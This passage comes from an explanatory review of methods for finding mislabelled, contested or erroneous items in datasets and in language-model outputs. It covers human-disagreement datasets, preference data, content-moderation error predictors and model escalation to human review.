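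A final review then led to edits on 323 of the 531 tasks that neither audit had flagged. Most of these edits changed only the files that run the tests, and many of the problems they fixed may never have affected a result. But in at least 77 tasks, or about 15% of the unflagged ones, the hidden tests enforced a requirement that was missing from the instructions, and the team had to add it. The same defect was the main problem in between 24% and 32% of the flagged tasks. It was therefore more common among flagged tasks, but more of the affected tasks were unflagged than flagged. This comparison is rough because the two groups went through different reviews.

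Dan and colleagues also held repairs to a stricter test than a reviewer's opinion. For each task the engineers repaired, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to write a fix from the new instructions alone. The researchers accepted the repair only if that fix passed the hidden tests.

### Logic formulas in which people checked every item

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unflagged items by having people check every item. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets of English sentences paired with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. One sentence in MALLS says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The recorded formula reverses this and states that every relaxing vacation includes both.

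Two researchers with training in logic reviewed 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items about whether the recorded formula was right, and settled these cases by discussion. They judged 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas to be wrong. They also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items as ambiguous, meaning that more than one translation was defensible. After they corrected the formulas, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, rose from 51% to 74% on FOLIO.

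Brunello and colleagues then asked how much of this work a model could have saved. Gemma received each sentence with its recorded formula and answered "yes" for a correct formula, "no" for a wrong one, or "?" for an uncertain case or an ambiguous sentence. Unless the answer was "yes", it also proposed a new formula. A reviewer following this method checks items with unreadable answers first, then the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. They simulated the review with a perfect annotator who corrects every item on sight, a simpler assumption than in the label-cleaning experiments, where the annotators were imperfect.

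With this method, the datasets reached 90% accuracy after the annotator had reviewed about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. In random order, the annotator would have had to review 76% of the original formulas in either dataset. The order of review cannot explain most of this reduction. About 57.5% of the FOLIO formulas were right at the start, so correcting 20% of them could raise accuracy only to 77.5%, even if every reviewed formula were wrong. On MALLS, correcting 5% could raise accuracy from 58% to at most 63%. The rest of the improvement came from formulas that Gemma had rewritten and no person had checked.

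The "yes" answers give a better idea of how well the model's judgments sort the items. They covered about half of each dataset, and more than 97% of the formulas in that half were right. On FOLIO, a reviewer who checked only the other half would therefore see at least 96% of the wrong formulas. The lift would be about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for checking half the items. Recall this high is unusual, and it may depend on the task, since a formula can be compared with its sentence without outside knowledge.

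Brunello and colleagues also tried a much simpler measure of difficulty, ordering the items from longest to shortest by the number of words in the sentence or symbols in the formula. Errors were more common among the longer items, so both orders beat random review at first. In FOLIO, longer items were wrong more often partly because 73 of the 275 items are stories of about six sentences each, and a mistake in any one sentence makes the whole item wrong.

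The model-guided method did much better than either length order. But the comparison also favors the model, because its corrections count towards the result while ordering by length corrects nothing. Brunello and colleagues also applied the length orders to formulas that Gemma had translated from scratch. This makes the comparison fairer, but those formulas still did not go through the second step of judgment and correction. A cleaner test would give both methods the same formulas and change only the order of review.

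The results also depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker one, the annotator had to review 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS to reach 90% accuracy, even with the best-performing prompts. Brunello and colleagues chose the review order after seeing how accurate each kind of answer was on these same datasets, so the savings on new data could be smaller. They advise checking a small sample before using the method on a new dataset, to make sure that the model rarely rejects correct formulas.

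## Comparisons with items that many people labelled

When a handful of reviewers disagree about an item, it is hard to tell whether one of them made a mistake or whether people in general disagree about it. A few datasets have dozens of labels for every item, enough to show how widely people disagree. Researchers can use these datasets to check whether the items that are hard for a model are also the ones people disagree about.

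### Measuring disagreement

Entropy, one of the uncertainty scores for models, also measures disagreement among annotators when it is computed from the share who chose each label instead of the model's probabilities. Dividing by $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of possible labels, puts it on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (votes split evenly across all labels). With three labels, a 50–50 split between two of them gives 0.63 and a 93–7 split gives 0.23.

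*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, the source of the simulated annotators in the label-cleaning experiments. The dataset contains 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, or about 51 per image. Each of the 2,571 participants sorted 200 images into ten classes. The images are only 32 pixels wide, which suited a study of disagreement because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects.

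ChaosNLI does the same for language. Its main task is natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of its 4,645 items (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). They chose 3,113 of these from the datasets SNLI and MNLI because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on the label. In the other 1,532, the annotator chooses which of two events better explains how a short story ends.

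The majority of 100 new labels differed from the majority of the original five for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One item pairs a text about a woman on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". In another item, the text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was also 3–2, but the new annotators split 50–50. A 3–2 vote therefore can't show whether a label is contested. If 60% of people favour a label, a majority of five annotators will choose it only 68% of the time, compared with 98% for a majority of 101.

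### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image models and compared their uncertainty with human entropy on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of photographs of faces with up to ten labels each for the emotion shown. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 for single models, and measuring disagreement among the eight models improved it only modestly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all the uncertainty methods it compares on images with several human labels. Even a perfect method would score below 1 on those images, because many of them have tied entropies.

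The counts from Singh and Pakrashi also show what a reviewer would gain by checking every image on which the eight models gave different answers:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images on which people disagreed | 64% | 72% |
| Images on which the models disagreed | 17% | 44% |
| Share of those on which people also disagreed | 84% | 88% |
| Recall of images on which people disagreed | 22% | 54% |
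| Lift | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Precision is high mainly because people disagreed about most of the images. On half of CIFAR-10H and a third of FER+, all eight models gave the same answer even though the annotators disagreed. Singh and Pakrashi call this a critical failure, but they count an image as disputed if even one annotator disagrees with the rest. If annotators misclick on 1% of images, about 40% of images with 51 labels will have at least one mistaken vote. The correlations are better evidence because a single mistaken vote among 51 raises an image's entropy only to about 0.04.

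The link between disagreement and wrong answers is much stronger in language tasks. Nie and colleagues sorted the ChaosNLI items by entropy and found that model accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. A reviewer of these models' errors would therefore see many contested items. Some of the fall in accuracy comes from how it is measured. If 55% of people choose one label and 45% choose another, a model that gives the second label is counted as wrong.

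The models' probabilities poorly predicted how people's votes were divided among the labels. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the SNLI items, the best model had a distance of 0.22, compared with 0.06 for a second group of 100 annotators. On the MNLI items, the models did no better than giving every label the same probability. The most accurate models were not consistently the closest to the human votes.

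Those models date from 2020 or earlier, but larger ones still have the problem. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds that language models are more uncertain about messages that annotators disagree on, but that larger models are more confident than smaller ones and further from the human labels.

Asking a language model directly how people would vote works better than asking it the question repeatedly and counting its answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. In 95% of their comparisons, the direct question better predicted which items would divide people. They also tested models trained to reason on problems with a single verifiable answer. On the items that divided people most, these models predicted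 the split better than their conventional counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Such models may therefore be a poor choice for finding items that have no single right answer.

### Dataset cartography

Unlike Singh and Pakrashi, who used scores from finished models, Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped each training example by its average confidence and its variability over training, a method they called dataset cartography. They checked the map against human agreement, using the five labels that each item in SNLI's development set already had. Agreement was high for examples with high confidence and often low for those with low confidence. Variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence provided. Low-confidence examples are therefore a better place to look for contested labels than the high-variability region they named "ambiguous".

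When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande and retrained the model, the flipped examples moved towards the same low-confidence region. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped labels. It made no mistakes on a test set of planted errors when it used confidence alone, but reached an F1 of only 70% when it used variability alone.

They applied the confidence-based classifier to the original labels and relabelled a sample of its results without seeing the recorded answers:

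| | WinoGrande | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged examples | 31 of about 40,000 | about 15,000 of 500,000 |
| Flagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | 67% | 76% |
| Unflagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | 13% | 4% |

If these rates hold for all of SNLI, reviewing the flagged 3% would find about 37% of the problems, a lift of 12. That estimate is fragile because the 4% rate among unflagged examples comes from only about two examples in a sample of 50. If the true rate were 10%, the lift would be about 6. In WinoGrande, the classifier flagged so few examples that reviewing them would find fewer than 1% of the problems.

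The recheck counted mislabelled and ambiguous examples together, so it doesn't show whether low confidence can separate them. The dataset of Weber-Genzel and colleagues provides a harder test because its annotators later judged their own explanations for their labels. For 129 of the 878 different labels given to the 500 items, no annotator still accepted their own explanation. These labels counted as errors, and the task was to rank them above the valid labels, many of which contradicted one another. Error-detection methods that use training dynamics, including dataset cartography, did much worse than GPT-4, which did worse than people.

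Examples in the high-variability region are also worth keeping. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable third of WinoGrande. It scored 87.6% on a separately built test, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the full dataset. On WinoGrande's own validation set, it scored only one percentage point lower than the model trained on the full dataset.

### Difficulty that people assign in advance

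People can also rate difficulty directly, by estimating how much work a question takes. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) used such ratings for a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Questions counted as easy if they took one reasoning step, medium if they combined several clauses or needed a calculation, and hard if they involved several legal instruments or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve language models tested. The steepest fall was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 83.1% to 68.8%.

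The test may have missed a weak relationship. Only 64 questions were hard, so a model's accuracy on them could easily be five percentage points too high or too low by chance. The scoring also compared each answer with a reference text, so it could reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Even so, the number of reasoning steps was not a reliable way to choose which answers to check.

The type of question was more informative. The models averaged 67% on numerical questions and between 78% and 92% on the other three types. One person with no background in finance or law, who answered 60 of the medium and hard questions, also did worst on the numerical ones, getting 9 of 16 right. This is only one reader, but the result suggests that people and models can find the same type of question hard for reasons that counting steps doesn't capture.

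### Why people disagree about preferences

Many questions put to annotators have no reference answer at all. To train language models, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two such datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why:

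| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

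A pair can have several reasons for disagreement, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the reasons. Still, differences in taste or interpretation were far more common than errors, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that these differences influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

Developers usually train a reward model on these choices. It gives each response a number $r$, and the gap between two numbers determines the probability that people will prefer the first response:

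$$\Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\qquad\qquad P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Reward models don't give nearly equal scores to the two responses in a disputed pair, although a model that captured annotators' disagreement would. When Zhang and colleagues used a small gap between the scores to identify strongly disputed pairs, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority choice didn't help.

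Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are still weak, but Zhang and colleagues used one of these models on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts. They inspected the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. In 21, some models had complied with a request that others refused, and 8 were ambiguous. They did not inspect a random sample for comparison, so we don't know how much more common such prompts were among these 50 than in the benchmark as a whole.

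Language models used as judges are no better at recognising disputed pairs. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of high-agreement pairs. In all 21 WildBench cases about refusal, the benchmark's judge preferred the response that complied.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

The same gap can be more useful for finding wrong labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better response in every pair, trained a reward model on those choices, and computed $\Delta$ with GPT-4o's choice as $y_1$. A low or negative gap means that GPT-4o's choice conflicts with the pattern of its other choices. They automatically reversed the choices with the most negative gaps, used human labels for the next lowest, and kept GPT-4o's choices where the gap was large. They then trained a new reward model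 and repeated the process. The human labels came from the existing datasets, not from new annotators.

On a dataset of conversations with AI assistants, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised agreement with human preferences on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting data and measured how often their responses beat those of a model without preference training:

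| Source of the preference labels | Conversations | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs accounts for only part of this result. The full method also repeats the human-labelled pairs several times in the training data and leaves out many of GPT-4o's doubtful choices. Without those two steps, accuracy on the conversations was 75.8% after five rounds of selected human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% with no human labels. The random comparison simply mixed human labels in with GPT-4o's, so it does not isolate the effect of selection. The experiment also treats the recorded human preference as correct, so it counts GPT-4o's choice of the other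 response as an error even when people would split evenly on the pair.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar finding on a much larger scale. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, but adding curated pairs improved it steadily. People had verified fewer than 500,000 of the curated pairs. This result supports checking preference data, but it doesn't show which pairs people should check.

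Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used the gap to decide which pairs to leave out. They define a pair's difficulty as its loss, $-\log P$, on a model that was not trained on that pair. They measure a response's reward by how much more probable preference training has made it. Leaving out the hardest pairs and training on the rest, from easy to hard, raised win rates on a standard test by 9% to 16%.

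Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset to find out whether they were mislabelled. Performance did not recover, and they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. But the test does not rule out a large minority of wrong labels, because if 30% had been wrong, reversing them all would have made 70% wrong. Reversing the labels of contested pairs would not help either, since neither order is right. Gao and colleagues argue instead that the pairs are too hard for the model, and they found that larger models could use more of them. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. A list of "too difficult" pairs therefore applies to one size of model, and some of its entries may need no correction.

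### Telling disagreement from careless work

Some disagreement between labellers comes from carelessness, and recording it as a difference of opinion would preserve mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that most research assumes label variation is either all noise or all genuine. Several studies have tried to separate noise from genuine variation.

The usual safeguard is to mix in questions with known answers. Peterson and colleagues showed an obvious image after every 20 and excluded the 14 participants who got fewer than 75% of these right. Nie and colleagues were stricter. About 40% of the people who applied to label the SNLI and MNLI items failed a test of five easy questions, and checks during the work removed another 14%. Those who stayed got about 92% of the known answers right, so even attentive annotators might cast about eight wrong votes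 in a hundred on a clear item. At that error rate, the 93–7 vote on the woman with headphones is consistent with a single right answer, but the 50–50 vote on the parachute is not.

When items have fewer labels, researchers can count an item as disputed only if more than one annotator dissents. Ni and colleagues required at least two annotators to disagree with the majority. If each of five annotators independently makes mistakes on 8% of items, 34% of items will have at least one mistake, but only 5% will have two or more.

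Repeating the measurement is another check. Nie and colleagues' second group of annotators closely reproduced the first group's votes, including on items that divided people. Random slips would add a similar number of stray votes to every item, so they could not explain why the same items divided both groups. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyses the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues and similarly finds that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, with certain pairs consistently agreeing or disagreeing. The data came from only four annotators, so this result may not apply to larger groups.

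### Responding to a contested label

One competent reviewer can often correct a wrong label. But if one expert chooses the label for the parachute item, the dataset will record an answer that half of all annotators reject, and every model that gives the other answer will be marked wrong.

Collecting more labels is a better first step, because it shows whether people disagree about the item. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents per label, so 100 labels cost up to about $5 per item. That is too expensive for a whole dataset but affordable for a short list of flagged items, and far fewer labels are often enough. With ten annotators, at most two will dissent from the majority 97% of the time on an item where 93% of people agree, but only 11% of the time on an item where people are evenly split.

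If the split persists, what to do about it depends on its cause. When annotators disagree about how a model should refuse a request, the guideline probably doesn't cover the case, and the team can decide on a rule and relabel the affected items. A prompt with two readings needs to be rewritten or paired with a response that asks the user which one they meant. Disagreements about length or style usually reflect real differences between users, so it is best to keep the votes as they are.

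Those recorded votes are useful for training. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image model on the full distribution of votes instead of a single label per image. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images of less similar objects, such as zebras in the class "horse". The models were also much less confident when they were wrong.

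Errors in a response differ from the other causes that Zhang and colleagues found. If one annotator prefers a response because they missed a false statement in it, asking more equally hurried people may only add votes for the wrong response. A single expert who checks the facts can settle that case.

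## Benchmark tests on language model outputs

In most of the tests so far, researchers trained the models themselves and had a recorded label for every example. A company that uses a language model to screen posts or answer customers usually has neither. It sends text to a model that another company trained and gets text back, so it can't look up how quickly the model learned an example or load copies saved during training. The developer's records may not help much either, because developers often train language models on most of the text only once, so there is no series of epochs over which to track an example.

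### Scores that work without training records

The substitute that takes the least computation is the probability that the model gave its own answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. If the whole answer is one token, such as "1" for a post that breaks the rules, its probability works like a classifier's top probability. Longer answers are harder to score this way because the probability is divided among the many possible wordings of the same claim, so a low value may only mean that the claim could be worded in other ways. Some providers also don't release these probabilities.

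Any model can give a confidence score from 0 to 100 when prompted, but it generates that score as text, and the score can change with the wording of the prompt. Measuring agreement between repeated answers also works with any model but takes more computation. A team that has already checked a few thousand answers can instead train a small separate model on several of these signals to predict whether a new answer is wrong.

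None of these scores measures whether the model is repeating something from its training data. Many of the difficulty scores for training examples are based on memorization, so memorization might also predict wrong answers.

### Memorization and wrong answers

Memorization could plausibly make a model's answers more accurate or less accurate. A model can correctly state a fact it has memorized, but it can also repeat a familiar phrase where it doesn't belong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* on OLMo 2, an open model with searchable training text. They studied chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning before giving a result.

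Their measure is different from Feldman and Zhang's memorization score, which would require retraining the model. For each token in an answer, they take the 20 tokens $x_1,\dots,x_{20}$ that the model rated most probable at that point and compute

$$\rho\Big(\big\{P(x_i\mid c)\big\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \big\{f(w\,x_i)\big\}_{i=1}^{20}\Big)$$

where $c$ is all the text so far, $w$ is the stretch of text just before the token, $f$ counts how often $w$ followed by $x_i$ occurs in the training data, and $\rho$ is a rank correlation. (They make $w$ as long as possible while the training data still contain it followed by the token that the model chose.) A value near 1 means that the model's preferences closely follow the frequency of phrases in its training text. Two variants count how often the candidate tokens occur together with important words from the question or from earlier in the answer. The token's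 memorization score is the highest of the three values.

In one example, "pitanga" occurs six times in the question's list of fruit, but the model writes that it appears 5 times. The wrong token, "5", scores 0.81 for the words just before it, because "appearing 5" is common in the training text. It scores only 0.03 for the words of the question.

Li and colleagues used four tasks: word problems in mathematics, plain calculations, counting items in a list and capitalizing book titles. They also made rarer versions of each, for example by writing the numbers in binary or asking for a capital letter only on the last word. They took 200 correct and 200 wrong answers per task and version, and scored one reasoning step from each. For a wrong answer, this was the first step that a separate grading model marked as faulty. For a correct answer, it was the step with the lowest grade. They report average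 scores for the smaller of two OLMo 2 models, on word problems and capitalization:

| Version of the task | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0.392 | 0.356 |
| Rare | 0.443 | 0.468 |

Correct answers had higher memorization scores than wrong answers on common versions, but lower scores on rare versions. The larger model showed the same reversal.

This makes a fixed threshold almost useless. A reviewer who checked every answer above some score would tend to pick out correct answers to common questions and wrong answers to rare ones. In an even mix of the four groups, the average score is 0.418 for correct answers and 0.412 for wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancel. A threshold of 0.42 would separate rare questions from common ones better than it would separate wrong answers from right ones. That might still help where rare questions cause more errors.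 On the word problems, the larger model's accuracy fell from 82% on the common version to 26% on the rare ones, but on capitalization it rose from 27% to 53%. The reviewer would have to know how common each question was and whether a high score indicated a right or wrong answer for questions of that kind.

The gaps are also small, at 0.036 and 0.025. Without knowing how much individual scores vary, we can't tell how many answers even the right threshold would sort correctly.

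The score was more useful for finding the mistake within a step already known to be faulty. The highest-scoring token was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random, or about 2.2 times as often. This ratio was nearly 3 on the word problems and 1.7 on capitalization. GPT-4o labeled which tokens were wrong. The score could help someone diagnose an error, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to open. Computing it also requires an indexed copy of the training text, which is available for few models.

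### Predicting errors in content moderation

Token probabilities and stated confidence are easier to obtain, and a predictor can combine them. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, built such a predictor for content moderation. They asked language models whether an item broke a given rule and required a one-digit answer: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the rule itself was unclear. From each reply they took the probabilities of the leading tokens, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it had answered 2 or 3. They then trained a simple linear model to predict from these signals whether the reply was correct.

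The two "inconclusive" answers are useful. A post with missing context can go to a senior reviewer, and a post that the rules don't clearly cover gives the team a reason to rewrite them.

They tested the predictor on OpenAI's public set of 1,680 English texts, labelled for categories such as hate and violence, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The baselines each used one signal: the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, or the entropy. The test sets held about 900 text judgments with 150 errors and about 300 video judgments with 45 errors. The table compares the predictor with the cheapest baseline for each model:

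| Test set and model | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, predictor | Sent to people, baseline | Sent to people, predictor | Reported cost, baseline | Reported cost, predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | 331 | 148 | $132 | $38 |
| Text, GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.91 | 275 | 151 | $74 | $51 |
| Text, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.81 | 0.88 | 315 | 227 | $122 | $77 |
| Video, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 107 | 80 | $37 | $22 |
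| Video, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.68 | 90 | 20 | $51 | $40 |
| Video, Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 17 | 65 | $36 | $36 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the predictor ranked errors much better than any single signal. With GPT-4o on text, the ranking hardly improved, but the number of items sent to people still fell by almost half, so most of that reduction must come from a better cut-off. On the videos, the predictor ranked Gemini's errors less accurately than the baseline did, but its reported cost was lower because it sent far fewer items to people.

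The reported costs need some care. With $c_e$ for the cost of an undetected error and $c_r$ for the cost of a review, Bachar and colleagues compute

$$C=c_e\cdot(\text{errors missed})+(c_r-c_e)\cdot(\text{errors caught})+c_r\cdot(\text{correct answers reviewed})$$

The middle term subtracts the loss from an error whenever a reviewer catches one. But a caught error already adds nothing to the first term, so the formula double-counts the benefit of catching it.

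If nobody reviews anything, the 150 text errors cost $127, or about $0.85 each. A review costs about 64% of that, or $0.54, so 148 reviews should cost $80, which is more than the reported total of $38. Working back from the reported figures, reviewers would catch about 100 of GPT-4o-mini's errors and miss about 50. Counting each error once, the total is roughly $120 with the predictor, $220 with the baseline and $127 with no review. The predictor is still far cheaper than the baseline, but only slightly cheaper than no review.

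Reviewing the items that the predictor sent to people barely saved money, because a review costs 64% as much as an error. At that price, even a perfect reviewer is worth paying only for items with at least a 64% chance of being wrong. About 68% of the items sent for review were wrong, a lift of about 4. If errors cost ten times as much as reviews, the same list would save a great deal.

Bachar and colleagues also tried having the models reason in writing before they answered. This raised the models' confidence without making it more accurate, so they left the reasoning out of their main results. Stated confidence added information beyond the token probabilities, since removing it raised reported costs by roughly 5% to 15%. The method needs checked answers for training, about 3,500 for the texts and 800 for the videos.

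### Letting the model decide when to ask

A company could skip the separate predictor and let the language model decide when to ask for human review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well eight models make that decision. They apply Chow's rule, under which a model with a perfect reviewer should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Miscalibration shifts this cut-off, so a model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points will act when its true chance of being right is only 65%. The expected cost of acting is then $0.35\times4=1.4$ times that of a review, so asking a person would have been cheaper.

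The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether guests would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people had marked a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. In the main condition, each prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy given in the prompt and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

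That level ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, whose fitted lines stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the level. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, while the levels for the small and large Qwen3.5 models were 56% and 81%. The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these levels was wrong in itself. But a level of 53% suits a task where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% suits one where it costs about 11 times as much. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore change its risk policy without noticing.

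To estimate the accuracy implied by the models' escalation decisions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left the accuracy figure out of the prompt, then found which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its true 78%, but it was 38 points too low for some types of case and 27 points too high for others. The method is indirect, and some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as stated accuracy rose, so individual estimates may be far off.

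DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, and gave them more room to reason. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the right choice under the 75% rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
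| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had not trained on.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the right choice depended only on the accuracy figure in the prompt and not on whether the particular prediction was wrong. When the researchers removed the figure, the trained model's score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to use an estimate of its accuracy but not how to produce one, so it generated an arbitrary figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. At a cost ratio of 50, this still led to the right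 choice, because the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% likely to be right. At a ratio of 4, where the choice depends on the true accuracy, the score was only 48% to 68%.

### Errors that repeated answers do not reveal

Repeated sampling only measures how much the model's answers vary, so it can't provide that estimate. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 60% of trials ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$). At 99%, they will all agree in about 90%. Taking more samples measures the variation more precisely but can't show that the most common answer is wrong. Wu and Xiao found many of these consistent errors in their tests.

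A more general argument is that language models have a limited ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The same model produces both the answer and the confidence in it, so a missing fact or a misread question will usually affect both. Developers also train models to check their work, which removes many of the mistakes a model can recognise. The remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones it can't recognise. On this view, confidence could become less useful for finding errors even as accuracy improves.

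On the moderation texts, the single-signal baselines had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.91, so the models' probabilities held a good deal of information about their errors. AUROCs on videos were lower, from 0.62 to 0.85. A reviewer who follows these scores will find many errors but should expect to miss those the model made with high confidence, especially on unfamiliar material.

An independent source of evidence can help with errors that a model makes with high confidence. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) tested one such source on systems that detect attacks on computer networks. These systems are not language models, but they show clearly what happens when a model receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Tao and Jiang trained each detector without one type of attack, then added that attack to the test data. The detectors often classified it as harmless with high confidence, so it ranked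 low on a list ordered by uncertainty.

PairAudit compares the detector's prediction for each item with its predictions for connected items. It may be normal for a shared server to look harmless when its neighbours look malicious, so the method checks whether the pattern is unusual for an item with those features. PairAudit proposes replacing up to a third of the uncertainty list with the most unusual items.

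Before making the change, it runs a small trial. Reviewers check randomly chosen pairs, each with one proposed item and one that it would replace. If the results give at least a 95% probability that the remaining replacements would uncover more errors, the method goes ahead. Otherwise it returns to the original list. All of these checks count towards the budget, which was 10% of the items:

| Dataset and unseen attack | Reviews | Errors found by uncertainty | Errors found by PairAudit | Errors found by Trust Score |
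| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNSW-NB15, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS2017, DoS Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON-IoT, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit found between 21% and 77% more errors than the uncertainty list. Trust Score, an older method that measures how close an item is to known examples of its predicted class, found more errors than PairAudit on two datasets but fewer than the uncertainty list on the other two. On X-IIoTID, PairAudit found 461 more errors on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on familiar traffic.

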